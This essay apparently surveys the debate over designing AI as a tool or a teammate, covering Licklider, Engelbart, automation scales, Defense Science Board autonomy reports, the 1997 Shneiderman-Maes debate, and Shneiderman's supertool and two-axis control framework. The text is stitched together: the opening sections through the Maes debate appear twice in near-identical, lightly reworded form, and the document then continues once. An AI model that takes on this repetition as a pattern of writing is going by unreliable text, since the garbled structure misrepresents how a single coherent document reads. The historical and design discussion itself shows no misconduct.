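# AI as Supertool or Teammate: The Human-Centered Case for Tools and the Replies from Teaming Research

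## Where the dispute comes from

Researchers who study how people work with machines disagree about whether to design artificial intelligence as a tool or as a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the leading advocate for tools. He wants AI to be a "supertool", his word for a highly automated device that greatly increases what its user can do while the user stays in control. He thinks that designers who call their machines teammates end up building worse ones. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming reply that a machine can be a team player even if it is not human, not equal to the people around it, and not in charge of them. The two sides disagree partly about the word "teammate", but also about who is responsible for a system's failures, how much people rely on it, and which products companies choose to build.

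The people in this dispute come mostly from three overlapping fields. Human-computer interaction grew up alongside the personal computer. Its researchers build interfaces, the screens, menus, sliders and pointing methods people use to operate software, and measure how long users take to learn them and how many errors they make. Human factors engineering is older and typically deals with aircraft cockpits, nuclear control rooms and military equipment. Its practitioners fit displays, procedures and training to the limits of human attention and memory, and study the accidents that result from a bad fit. Human-autonomy teaming is the youngest field and grew largely out of human factors. It studies people and autonomous systems that work interdependently toward a shared goal, each in its own role, often by having volunteers and software carry out a simulated mission together.

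### Partner or instrument

Both ideals predate any machine that could meet them. The idea of the computer as partner goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its central term from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the fig, so each depends on the other. Licklider contrasted this partnership with two existing arrangements, neither of which he wanted. In one, which he called "mechanically extended man" after an earlier writer, the machine extends the operator's reach or vision, and the operator supplies all the initiative. In the other, engineers have automated nearly everything, and the people who remain mostly do the jobs engineers could not automate.

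Licklider's argument for a computer partner began with a diary. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. At one point he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He was both the experimenter and the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The diary gives a fair idea of which chores a scientist might hand over, but it didn't test whether the partnership he had in mind would work.

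In the partnership Licklider described, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covers. The computer turns hypotheses into models, runs them against data, plots the graphs and makes simple evaluations of possible courses of action. Licklider hoped that a person would come to think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and that this would help in formulating problems as well as solving them. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and estimated that the period of joint work would last perhaps fifteen years, though he said it might be ten or five hundred.

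Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a different programme in a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, Tong (2026) traces the tool ideal to this report. Engelbart wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He set out to improve a whole system, which he called H-LAM/T: a human together with language (the concepts in which the person thinks), artifacts (including the computer and its display), methodology and training. He thought these had to develop together, so a better machine would not be enough by itself. His 1968 public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and real-time text editing showed what some of the artifacts might look like.

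Tong calls the difference between Licklider and Engelbart the original schism of the field and reads Licklider's partner as "co-equal". Licklider did not go that far. He left the goals and the final judgment to people, "at least in the early years", and gave the computer a clearly secondary status in diagnosis and pattern-matching. The gap between the two men is also narrower than a schism, since both left a person directing the work. Licklider expected the machine to contribute to the thinking, for instance by finding flaws in a line of reasoning, whereas Engelbart, at least on Tong's account, counted it as part of the equipment a person thinks with.

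### Levels of automation, and the word "autonomy"

Neither man offered a way to say how much of a job the machine was doing. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank supplied one in 1978, a ten-level scale in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose an airliner's planned route runs into a storm. At level 1 the crew work out a new route themselves. From level 2 to level 4 a computer does more of the choosing, from listing possible routes to recommending one, but the crew still make the change. At level 5 the computer selects a route and flies it once the crew approve, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless they stop it in time. At level 7 it changes course and must report afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the crew ask, and at level 9 only if its program determines that they should know. At level 10 the computer determines whether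 to change course and whether to tell anyone.

The scale is easy to understand, and it gave people a way to rate how automated a system is. But it has only one dimension, so it treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control and cannot represent a system that is high in both. Shneiderman's later framework puts automation and human control on separate axes for this reason.

A Defense Science Board task force made a different complaint in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, and the task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy". It advised the department to abandon the levels altogether. It argued that a single aircraft can be at several levels at once, since an operator may hand over some functions and keep others, and that the sensible split changes during a mission. Its main objection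 was that the levels focused designers on the computer instead of its work with the operator. The task force blamed this approach for brittle systems, unplanned increases in staff and training, and new kinds of failure, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire. It based this judgment on the literature and field experience, and nobody had run the same programme with and without the levels. The criticism covered a whole family of scales, of which Sheridan and Verplank's is the best-known ancestor.

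The same committee later tried to distinguish automation from autonomy. In the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), an automated system follows prescriptive rules and can never deviate from them. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A thermostat is automated, while an undersea vehicle that searches for mines and draws up a new search plan when the current pushes it off course has some autonomy. According to the study, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries.

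After defining autonomy, the Board added that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, so it would sometimes refer to autonomous capabilities and avoid calling the whole system autonomous. The 2012 task force had been blunter, saying that the word made the press and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, although human operators supervise every such system at some level. On the Board's account, people delegate autonomy in limited amounts, and a machine can have a good deal of it under supervision. This view is equally acceptable to Shneiderman, who wants the supervision to be prominent, and to the teaming researchers, who never assumed that a teammate had to be free of direction.

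The vocabulary of teams had entered official planning by the time of the 2016 study, which sorted the technology that autonomous systems need into four groups: sensing, deciding, acting and "Team". The Board thought that machines whose behaviour people can observe and redirect were likely in the near term, and that shared "mental models", in which person and machine can each predict the other, might come in the long term. By its count, the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles were still remotely operated.

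### Shneiderman against Maes, 1997

Shneiderman had an earlier version of this dispute with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, before "teammate" was the word at issue. At two conferences in early 1997, they debated software agents, by which Maes meant programs that act on a user's behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he had coined in 1982. The user sees the objects of interest on the screen, points at them, and acts in small, quick, reversible steps whose results appear within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users dragged sliders to filter them, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 were left. A similar display showed 4,700 young offenders in Maryland and how long each had waited for a decision on treatment.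 His team suspected a bug when they saw odd lines across the plot, but clicking on the points revealed drug raids, in which the police had brought in a group of young people on one day on the same charge. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person notices at a glance. He also argued that users who see and control what is happening can take responsibility for the outcome, which he called the central issue of the debate.

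Maes argued for agents because users were overloaded. A computer in the 1970s held files that its owner had put there, but the Web was vast, unstructured and different every day, and most of its new users had no training. She said that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate. Unlike ordinary software, her agents were personalized, took the initiative, kept running while the user did something else, and adapted as the user's interests changed. Her Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out until the end of two months. On the question of control, she compared the agent to a car mechanic. She did not know exactly how he would fix the car and did not mind, as long as the job was more or less satisfactory.

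Maes agreed that agents complement but cannot replace direct manipulation, that a person who delegates gives up some control and some chance to learn, and that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He said users want an interface they can predict, but "below the table" there may be room for algorithms that adapt, much as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture when the driver steps on the gas. He had looked for agents on the website of Firefly, a recommendation service that Maes had helped found, and saw only a pleasant interface with things to click on. Maes replied that the agent was there, tracking preferences and making suggestions.

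By this stage the two sides were describing nearly the same product under different names, but I think the difference in names still mattered to Shneiderman, because he thought the labels did damage.

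## Where the dispute comes from

Researchers who study how people work with machines disagree about whether to design artificial intelligence as a tool or as a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the leading advocate for tools. He wants AI to be a "supertool", his word for a highly automated device that greatly increases what its user can do while the user stays in control. He thinks that designers who call their machines teammates end up building worse ones. Human-autonomy teaming researchers reply that a machine can be a team player even if it is not human, not equal to the people around it, and not in charge of them. The two sides disagree partly about the word "teammate" and partly about who is responsible for a system's failures, how far people rely on it, and which products companies choose to build.

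The people involved come mostly from three overlapping fields. Human-computer interaction grew up alongside the personal computer. Its researchers build interfaces, meaning the screens, menus, sliders and pointing methods people use to operate software, and measure how long users take to learn them and how many errors they make. Human factors engineering is older and typically deals with aircraft cockpits, nuclear control rooms and military equipment. Its practitioners fit displays, procedures and training to the limits of human attention and memory, and study the accidents that result from a bad fit. Human-autonomy teaming is the youngest and grew largely out of human factors. It studies people and autonomous systems that work interdependently toward a shared goal, each in its own role, often by having volunteers and software carry out a simulated mission together.

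### Partner or instrument

Both ideals predate any machine that could meet them. The idea of the computer as partner goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) took its central term from biology, where the fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the fig. Licklider preferred this kind of partnership to two arrangements that already existed. In one, "mechanically extended man", the machine extends the operator's arm or eye and the operator supplies all the initiative. In the other, engineers have automated nearly everything, and the people who remain mostly do the jobs that the engineers could not automate.

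Licklider's argument for the computer as a partner began with a diary. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had defined the ratio of speech to noise differently, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. Licklider was the diary's only subject as well as its author, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The diary gives a fair idea of which chores a scientist might hand over to a computer, but it does not test whether the partnership he had in mind would work.

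In the partnership Licklider proposed, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle rare situations that nobody has written a program for. The computer turns hypotheses into models, runs them against data, plots graphs and does basic evaluations of possible courses of action. He hoped that people would come to think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and that this would help them formulate problems as well as solve them. He expected the partnership to end eventually, conceding that machines might one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He guessed that it would last perhaps fifteen years, but said it could be ten or five hundred.

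Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a different programme in a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, treats it as the origin of the tool ideal. Engelbart wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He aimed to improve a whole system, which he labelled H-LAM/T: a human together with language (the concepts in which the person thinks), artifacts (including the computer and its display), methodology and training. These had to develop together, so building a better machine was only part of the job. In 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and real-time text editing, which showed what some of the artifacts might look like.

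Tong calls the difference between Licklider and Engelbart the field's original schism and describes the computer in Licklider's partnership as "co-equal", which goes further than Licklider did. Licklider left the goals and the final judgment to people, "at least in the early years", and gave the computer a clearly secondary status in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Both men kept a person in charge of the work. Licklider expected the machine to contribute to the thinking, for instance by finding flaws in a line of reasoning, whereas Engelbart, at least on Tong's account, saw it as part of the equipment a person thinks with.

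### Levels of automation, and the word "autonomy"

Neither ideal included a way to describe how much of a job the machine was doing. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank supplied a ten-level scale for this in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose an airliner's planned route runs into a storm. At level 1 the crew work out a new route themselves. From level 2 to level 4 a computer does more of the choosing, from listing possible routes to recommending one, but the crew still make the change. At level 5 the computer selects a route and flies it once the crew approve, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless they stop it in time. At level 7 it changes course and must report afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the crew ask, and at level 9 only if its program determines that they should know. At level 10 the computer determines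 whether to change course and whether to tell anyone.

The scale is easy to understand, and it gave engineers a common way to describe how automated a system is. But on a single axis, more automation always means less human control, so the scale has no place for a system with high levels of both. Shneiderman's later framework therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes.

A different complaint came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. For the Board's 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and advised the department to abandon the levels. It argued that a single aircraft can be at several levels at once, since an operator may hand over some functions and keep others, and that the sensible split changes during a mission. Its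 main objection was that the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on its work with the operator. The task force associated existing design methods with brittle systems, unsustainable increases in staff and training, and new kinds of failure, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire. These were expert judgments based on the literature and field experience, not experimental results, and they applied to a whole family of scales, of which Sheridan and Verplank's is the best-known ancestor.

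The Defense Science Board later tried to distinguish automation from autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). In the study's terms, an automated system follows prescriptive rules and can never deviate from them. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to achieve a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A thermostat is automated, while an undersea vehicle that searches for mines and draws up a new search plan when the current pushes it off course has some autonomy. According to the Board, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries.

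The Board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it would sometimes speak of autonomous capabilities and avoid calling the whole system autonomous. The 2012 task force had said more bluntly that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, although human operators supervise every such system at some level. On this account, people delegate autonomy in limited amounts, and a machine can have a good deal of it under supervision. Shneiderman can accept that because he wants the supervision to be prominent, and the teaming researchers can accept it because they do not claim that a teammate must be free of direction.

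By 2016, official planning had adopted the language of teams. The Defense Science Board sorted the technology that autonomous systems need into four groups: sensing, deciding, acting and teaming. It thought that machines whose behaviour people can observe and redirect were likely in the near term, and that shared "mental models" might come in the long term. It also reported that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles were still remotely controlled.

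### Shneiderman against Maes, 1997

Shneiderman had an earlier version of this dispute with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, before "teammate" was the word at issue. They disagreed about software agents, by which Maes meant programs that act on a user's behalf. They debated at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

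Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he had coined in 1982. The user points at objects on the screen and acts in small, quick, reversible steps whose results appear within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users dragged sliders to remove the ones they did not want, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 were left. A similar display showed how long each of 4,700 young offenders had waited for a decision on treatment. His team suspected that odd lines across the plot were a bug, but clicking on the points revealed drug raids, in which the police had brought in a group of young people on one day on the same charge. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything that people notice at a glance. He called responsibility the central issue of the debate, and argued that users can take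 responsibility for the outcome when they see and control what is happening.

Maes argued for agents because users were overloaded. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held only the files its owner put there. The Web was vast, unstructured and different every day, and many of its new users had no training. At some point, she said, people with too much to do have to delegate. Her agents worked from each user's habits and preferences, took the initiative, kept running while the user did something else, and adapted as the user's interests changed. One set of agents, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out until the end of two months. On control, she compared the agent to a car mechanic. She did not know exactly how he would fix the car and did not mind, as long as he did the job more or less satisfactorily.

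Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes agreed that agents complement direct manipulation and cannot replace it, that a person who delegates gives up some control and some chance to learn, and that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He said users want an interface they can predict, but "below the table" there may be room for algorithms that adapt, much as a car engine adjusts itself while the driver steps on the gas. He had looked for agents on the website of Firefly, a recommendation service that Maes had helped start, and saw only a pleasant interface with things to click on. Maes replied that the site did have an agent, which tracked preferences and made suggestions.

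By this stage Shneiderman and Maes were close to describing the same product under two names, but Shneiderman thought the names did damage. He said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents narrowed designers' imagination and undermined human responsibility, and he could point to numerous press articles that treated the computer as the responsible party. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she did not see why the problem was any worse for agents than for other software.

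Maes pointed out that they also had different users in mind. Shneiderman's were mostly professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people on the open Web, and she had deliberately kept to tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong page, does little harm. When a questioner raised cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman turned to supervisory control, long associated with Sheridan, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine carries out the lower-level actions. He said that operators who cannot predict what the automation will do switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. On the main question, both speakers relied on demonstrations and analogies, and neither reported a study that compared an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task. An audience member told Shneiderman that his handsome visualizations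 were beside the point, since everybody wanted good interfaces and he had shown no case of an agent doing harm.

The closest thing to such a case happened by accident. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they argued, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, photographed them with it, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred. Wexelblat did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow central area, and it had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that agents do not always do what people expect. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving the user too little feedback. The story supports Maes at least as well. Tong uses the modern digital camera as an example of the kind of product Shneiderman now recommends, highly automated but controlled by the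 user, and this camera misled its user without any talk of agents or teammates.

Maes has come to share some of the worry about agents. In 1995 she told *WIRED* that people would question who was responsible for an agent's actions, but that we would be unable to live without agents. Rogers asked her about them again for the same magazine in January 2025, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She was as hopeful as ever about personal automation, but she called the engineers now building agents "extremely naive" about how people use them, and said they optimize the technology and neglect the human side. She warned that the systems are still easy to trick, that users trust their answers when they should not, and that the engineers' recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding.

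The dispute is over whether designers should build AI systems as tools that people operate or as teammates that share the work with people. Shneiderman and his allies argue that the word "teammate" misplaces responsibility, encourages overtrust (relying on a system more than its reliability warrants), and leads designers to overlook better designs.

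## What a supertool is

Shneiderman gave his shortest definition of supertools in an email exchange with Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who promotes the idea of AI teammates. Supertools, he wrote, let people "carry out tasks that are beyond what they can do by themselves". Endsley agreed that the AI of the time had no teammate-like qualities, but she wanted to know whether future systems could have them and what that would take. Shneiderman repeated his definition in 2023 in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (HCI International), which looks back on two years of his weekly notes to colleagues.

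Taken alone, the definition is too broad, since it also fits a crane or a good accountant. Shneiderman narrows it elsewhere by requiring that the user stay in control and that the device do what computers do well and people do badly, such as searching huge databases or filling a screen with live data. In slides for an October 2021 lecture, he listed spelling correction, text autocompletion, digital camera controls and navigation apps as supertools. Most people can spell without help, so "beyond what they can do" has to include doing something faster or with fewer mistakes.

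The most powerful item on that list is the Bloomberg Terminal, a subscription system that traders and analysts use to follow financial markets. Users type short commands to call up prices, news, charts and company accounts, and keep many of them on screen at once. Nobody could collect that much data by hand, but the user still chooses what to look at and what to do about it. Beginners need time to learn the commands, so the terminal suits trained professionals, the users Maes thought Shneiderman had in mind in 1997, better than the overloaded newcomers she was designing for.

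Shneiderman also uses the word loosely. In a 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he predicted "supertools and active appliances, rather than teammates, partners, and collaborators", and he mentioned Bloomberg Terminals together with NASA's control rooms and hospital monitoring displays. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he recommends four kinds of product, including supertools.

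### Emulating people and building useful things

Shneiderman traces the appeal of artificial teammates to a confusion between two research goals. Some researchers want to understand human abilities by building machines that match them, such as machines that see, walk or hold a conversation. Others want to use AI methods in products and services. In a 2020 article, *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals*, he called these the emulation goal and the application goal. In his 2022 book, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he renamed them science goals and innovation goals. He values both, but on the book's web page he wrote that designers go astray when they apply the lessons of emulation to products.

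Humanoid robots are his standard example. Honda's Asimo drew crowds at trade shows, but robots like it often struggled with basic tasks, while robot vacuum cleaners and smart thermostats, which look nothing like people, sold widely. This is decent evidence about the robots of that period, but weaker evidence that a humanlike form is always a mistake, because poor hands or software can just as easily make a robot fail.

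The two goals also share many methods. Face detection began as an attempt to give computers a human skill, and phones now use it to focus the camera. Shneiderman accepts this overlap because he wants AI methods inside the product, but he objects to copying the human form, manner or role in the parts that people interact with.

He explains this with four pairs of metaphors. Each pair contrasts an image from emulation research with the kind of product he would rather see. The wording of the pairs changed between 2020 and the chapter titles of the 2022 book.

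| 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|
| Intelligent agent or powerful tool | Intelligent agents and supertools |
| Simulated teammate or tele-operated device | Teammates and tele-bots |
| Autonomous system or supervisory control | Assured autonomy and control centers |
| Humanoid robot or mechanoid appliance | Social robots and active appliances |

Shneiderman joined his paired terms with "or" in 2020 and with "and" in his 2022 book, as the University of Maryland's outline of the book shows. In 2020 he hoped for "compromise designs" between the two sides, and in the book he recommends "combined designs", which put AI methods inside a product whose interface stays tool-like. But he still prefers one side of every pair, as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's reviewer observed (*Book Review*, 2022).

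A design that combines an intelligent agent with a supertool keeps the algorithm and lets the user steer it. A music service built as an intelligent agent might pick the next song based on what people play. In the combined version, software still ranks the songs, but listeners can change the ranking with sliders. Similarly, shoppers in an online store can narrow a search with checkboxes. Both examples come from an account of the book in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022).

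A designer who aims for a teammate tries to build a partner, often a robot, that behaves as much like a cooperative person as possible. Shneiderman's alternative is the tele-bot, a device that acts at a distance under human control. A design that combines the two uses algorithms, sensors and mechanical effectors for work that needs superhuman reach or precision, and leaves the high-level and sensitive decisions to people. Surgical robots and Mars rovers are the usual examples.

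Researchers who pursue assured autonomy want enough evidence that a system behaves well to let it run by itself. Shneiderman wants people to keep supervising it, even though his combined design lets software act alone where people would be too slow. They do this from a control center with rich displays, alerts and an audit trail, which is a log of the system's actions that investigators can review.

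Shneiderman's 2021 essay has a good household example of the last pair. An engineer inspired by social robots might build a machine that clears an older person's dinner table and loads the dishwasher. Shneiderman would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in. The combined design for appliances puts sensors, timers and machine learning into an object shaped for its job, just as a cash machine is shaped for its job and doesn't look like a bank teller.

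These are prompts for designers and make poor categories. The HFES reviewer found "considerable overlap" between them. For example, The Next Web counts financial software among the tele-bots, Shneiderman's slides list the Bloomberg Terminal as a supertool, and his 2021 essay groups it with control rooms. The slides also list an implanted heart pacemaker as an active appliance, although the patient does not operate it.

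### Two axes instead of one

The metaphors rest on the argument that a product can be both highly automated and highly controllable. Sheridan and Verplank's scale cannot show this because it is a single line, and Shneiderman admits that he drew the same line in one of his own textbooks. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the line with a square, with computer automation running from low to high along the bottom and human control from low to high up the side.

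A bicycle or a piano combines high human control with low automation, which riders and players want because they enjoy getting better. An airbag or a pacemaker combines high automation with low control because it has to act before anyone could intervene. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman wants most new designs to be high on both, especially those for complex, poorly understood tasks. In a later lecture, he put the elevator and the digital camera in this group, according to the minutes in PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society*.

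He also marked danger zones along two edges of the square. Excessive automation is at the far right, which he illustrated with the Boeing 737 MAX. Software on that aircraft could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, the manual did not describe the software, and two crashes killed 346 people. Excessive human control is along the top, and designers prevent it with interlocks. A self-cleaning oven stays locked while it is above 600°F, and pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

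His most detailed example is pain relief after surgery, for which he describes a design in each corner:

- A morphine drip bag delivers a fixed amount, with low automation and low control.
- An automatic dispenser varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors, none of which measures how much pain the patient feels. Automation is higher and control is still low.
- A hand trigger lets patients dose themselves, within limits. The device ignores further squeezes for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Control is high and automation is low.
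- In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning set the dose. The device explains why limits matter, and staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of such devices, deal with failures and review the logs.

With the hand trigger alone, patients control the size, frequency and total of their doses up to the safety limits. In the preferred design they still ask for relief, but software sets the size of the dose. Automation has taken over something the patient used to control, which is the trade-off the square was supposed to eliminate. In return, the patient gets explanations and probably better dosing. Most of the added human control belongs to the clinicians in the control center, and in June 2021 slides Shneiderman (2021) labelled the design "Patient-guided & clinician-monitored system". It may well be the best of the four devices,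 but "high human control" here combines the control of different people, and a patient in pain might not accept the clinicians' control as a replacement for their own.

The square also has no units. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future research, and without them two sympathetic readers can place the same device differently. He cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, reviewed his book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) and used the da Vinci surgical robot to illustrate high control with low automation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the instruments move only as the surgeon directs, but moving them well takes a good deal of computing.

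Shneiderman uses cars to illustrate the square. He places a 1980 car at high human control and modest automation, and the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation and inadequate human control. He hopes the cars of 2040 will be high on both. He offers no measurements for these positions, so the square shows only the direction he wants car design to take.

### The interface principles

Shneiderman's directions for reaching the top right corner concern the interface. A good design is comprehensible, predictable and controllable, he says, and the 2020 paper lists six rules for getting there, which he called the Prometheus Principles after the Greek god who gave people fire:

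- the interface works the same way throughout, so that users can settle on an intention, express it and change it;
- the screen always shows the things people are working on and what they can do with them;
- people act in small, quick steps that they can undo;
- the system responds to every step, so that users know it has registered;
- an indicator shows how far the work has got;
- a final message tells users that the job is done.

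An elevator follows most of them. The call button lights up when a passenger presses it, the floor display shows the car approaching, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Passengers don't need to know about the algorithm that distributes several elevators around a building. Firefighters and furniture movers have a separate override.

Much of this is direct manipulation, an idea from 1982 that Shneiderman had recommended for file icons and film databases and now recommends for machine learning. Automation adds a period when the machine is working and the person is not, and the book has a rule for it: preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution. In a navigation app, for example, the driver enters a destination and previews several routes with their times. The driver then picks one, perhaps a slower route along the coast, and starts. On the way, the app shows progress, and the driver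 can change the route or ignore the directions.

This rule depends mostly on the preview, because people can approve a plan sensibly only if the preview resembles what the machine will do. Such a preview is easy to provide for a route or a washing cycle, but harder for systems that work out each step as they go, such as AI agents.

### A phone camera, function by function

The camera is Shneiderman's favourite example of high control with high automation. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, he split taking a picture into smaller tasks. Users choose the composition, the zoom and the moment, and are usually happy to let algorithms set the aperture, colour balance and focus and correct for shaking hands. The table applies his method to a typical phone and adds sharing, which he leaves out.

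| Function | Who or what sets it at first | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (how light or dark the picture is) | Software, from the light reaching the sensor | The photographer moves a brightness slider, or edits the picture later |
| Focus | Software, often by finding a face | The photographer taps another part of the screen |
| Framing | The photographer, by pointing and zooming | The photographer crops the picture later |
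| Moment | The photographer, by pressing the button | The photographer sets a timer, or takes another picture |
| Sharing | The photographer, who picks the picture and the recipient | Software may suggest recipients, and may back up every picture once the owner allows it |

Each row has a single entry in the middle column. When the phone takes the picture, the lens has one focal distance, and either the software or the photographer's tap has set it. The old trade-off holds for that setting, and Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes it well enough. Focus is near level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless someone stops it, and framing is at level 1. Shneiderman's claim is true of the camera because photography involves many functions, and designers have automated some heavily and left others to the person.

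The two-dimensional framework applies to the whole task, a different unit from the one-dimensional scale's, so it doesn't refute that scale. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already moved partway toward this framework by dividing automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which could have its own level. Shneiderman knows that work but thinks it still implied that full automation was the goal. He has a point about that, but the two approaches can produce the same chart once a designer goes through a task function by function.

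Calling the camera highly controllable also requires a judgment about which functions matter. If they all counted equally, the owner of a modern phone would have much less control than the owner of a manual camera had. Shneiderman says that phone owners have kept the functions people care about, which is true for most people most of the time. But someone who wants to photograph a friend as a black silhouette against a sunset cares about exposure. Many phones merge several exposures to brighten dark areas, so the friend's face comes out visible, and the photographer has to find the exposure slider and work against the software. The phone's place on the square therefore depends on who is using it and what they want.

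The best argument for the framework is that people can gain control over a result by giving up control over the means. Someone with a thermostat no longer decides when the furnace fires but controls the temperature much better. Cruise control does the same for speed. This exchange is good only when the machine reliably delivers the result and the person can tell when it hasn't.

Shneiderman divides control by time as well as by function. A thermostat runs the heating from minute to minute, while the household sets the daily schedule and switches to cooling in summer. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly minute by minute, ground staff revise the flight plan over hours, and managers schedule maintenance by the week. One person or one piece of software sets a given variable at any instant, but people can have a great deal of control over a longer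 period through the limits and goals they set.

He relies heavily on the override to deal with mistakes. Autofocus may pick out a bush in front of the person, and he notes that "knowledgeable users" can tap the right spot. Users do need to be knowledgeable, as Wexelblat's blurred pictures of the 1997 debate showed. People can use an override only if they notice the error in time and know what to do. A phone makes that easy by showing the picture at once, and a ruined snapshot does very little harm.

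Driving is much less forgiving, as Shneiderman's own breakdown shows. He would leave route selection mostly to people, allow high automation for parking and, in some circumstances, full automation for staying in lane, and require full human control when emergency vehicles are nearby, since the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. Each assignment makes sense separately, but the functions interact. A driver whose car has been keeping its own lane for an hour has to see the ambulance, understand the situation and take over within seconds. Dividing up the functions is most of the design work for the camera, because they hardly interfere with one another, but a car's designer also has to plan for the handover. Shneiderman lists fatigue and loss of vigilance among his caveats, and suggests alerts and immediate feedback to keep drivers engaged.

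A task can therefore combine high control with high automation if people can separate its functions, keep the ones they care about, and see and undo mistakes in the rest without much trouble. A camera easily meets these conditions. The square alone doesn't establish that a new product does, so someone has to show it for each one.

### Objections in print

Most published reviewers like the framework but criticize minor parts of it. The HFES reviewer called Shneiderman a kindred spirit and said he echoed points the human factors community had been making for 40 years, but wanted more references to that community's recent research. The gap matters because much of the experimental work on how people behave when they supervise automation comes from that community, and it bears directly on whether an override works in practice.

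Taylor objected to the advice to use supertools instead of robots, arguing that some jobs need a physical body, such as operating through incisions too small for a surgeon's hands. This objection mostly fails, since Shneiderman's tele-bots are physical machines and he uses the da Vinci robot as an example of one. She also objected that his approach needs software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders to plan together, which takes money and time that many organizations don't have. That objection is harder to answer, and reviewers of the book had no comparison of what such a process costs with what it prevents.

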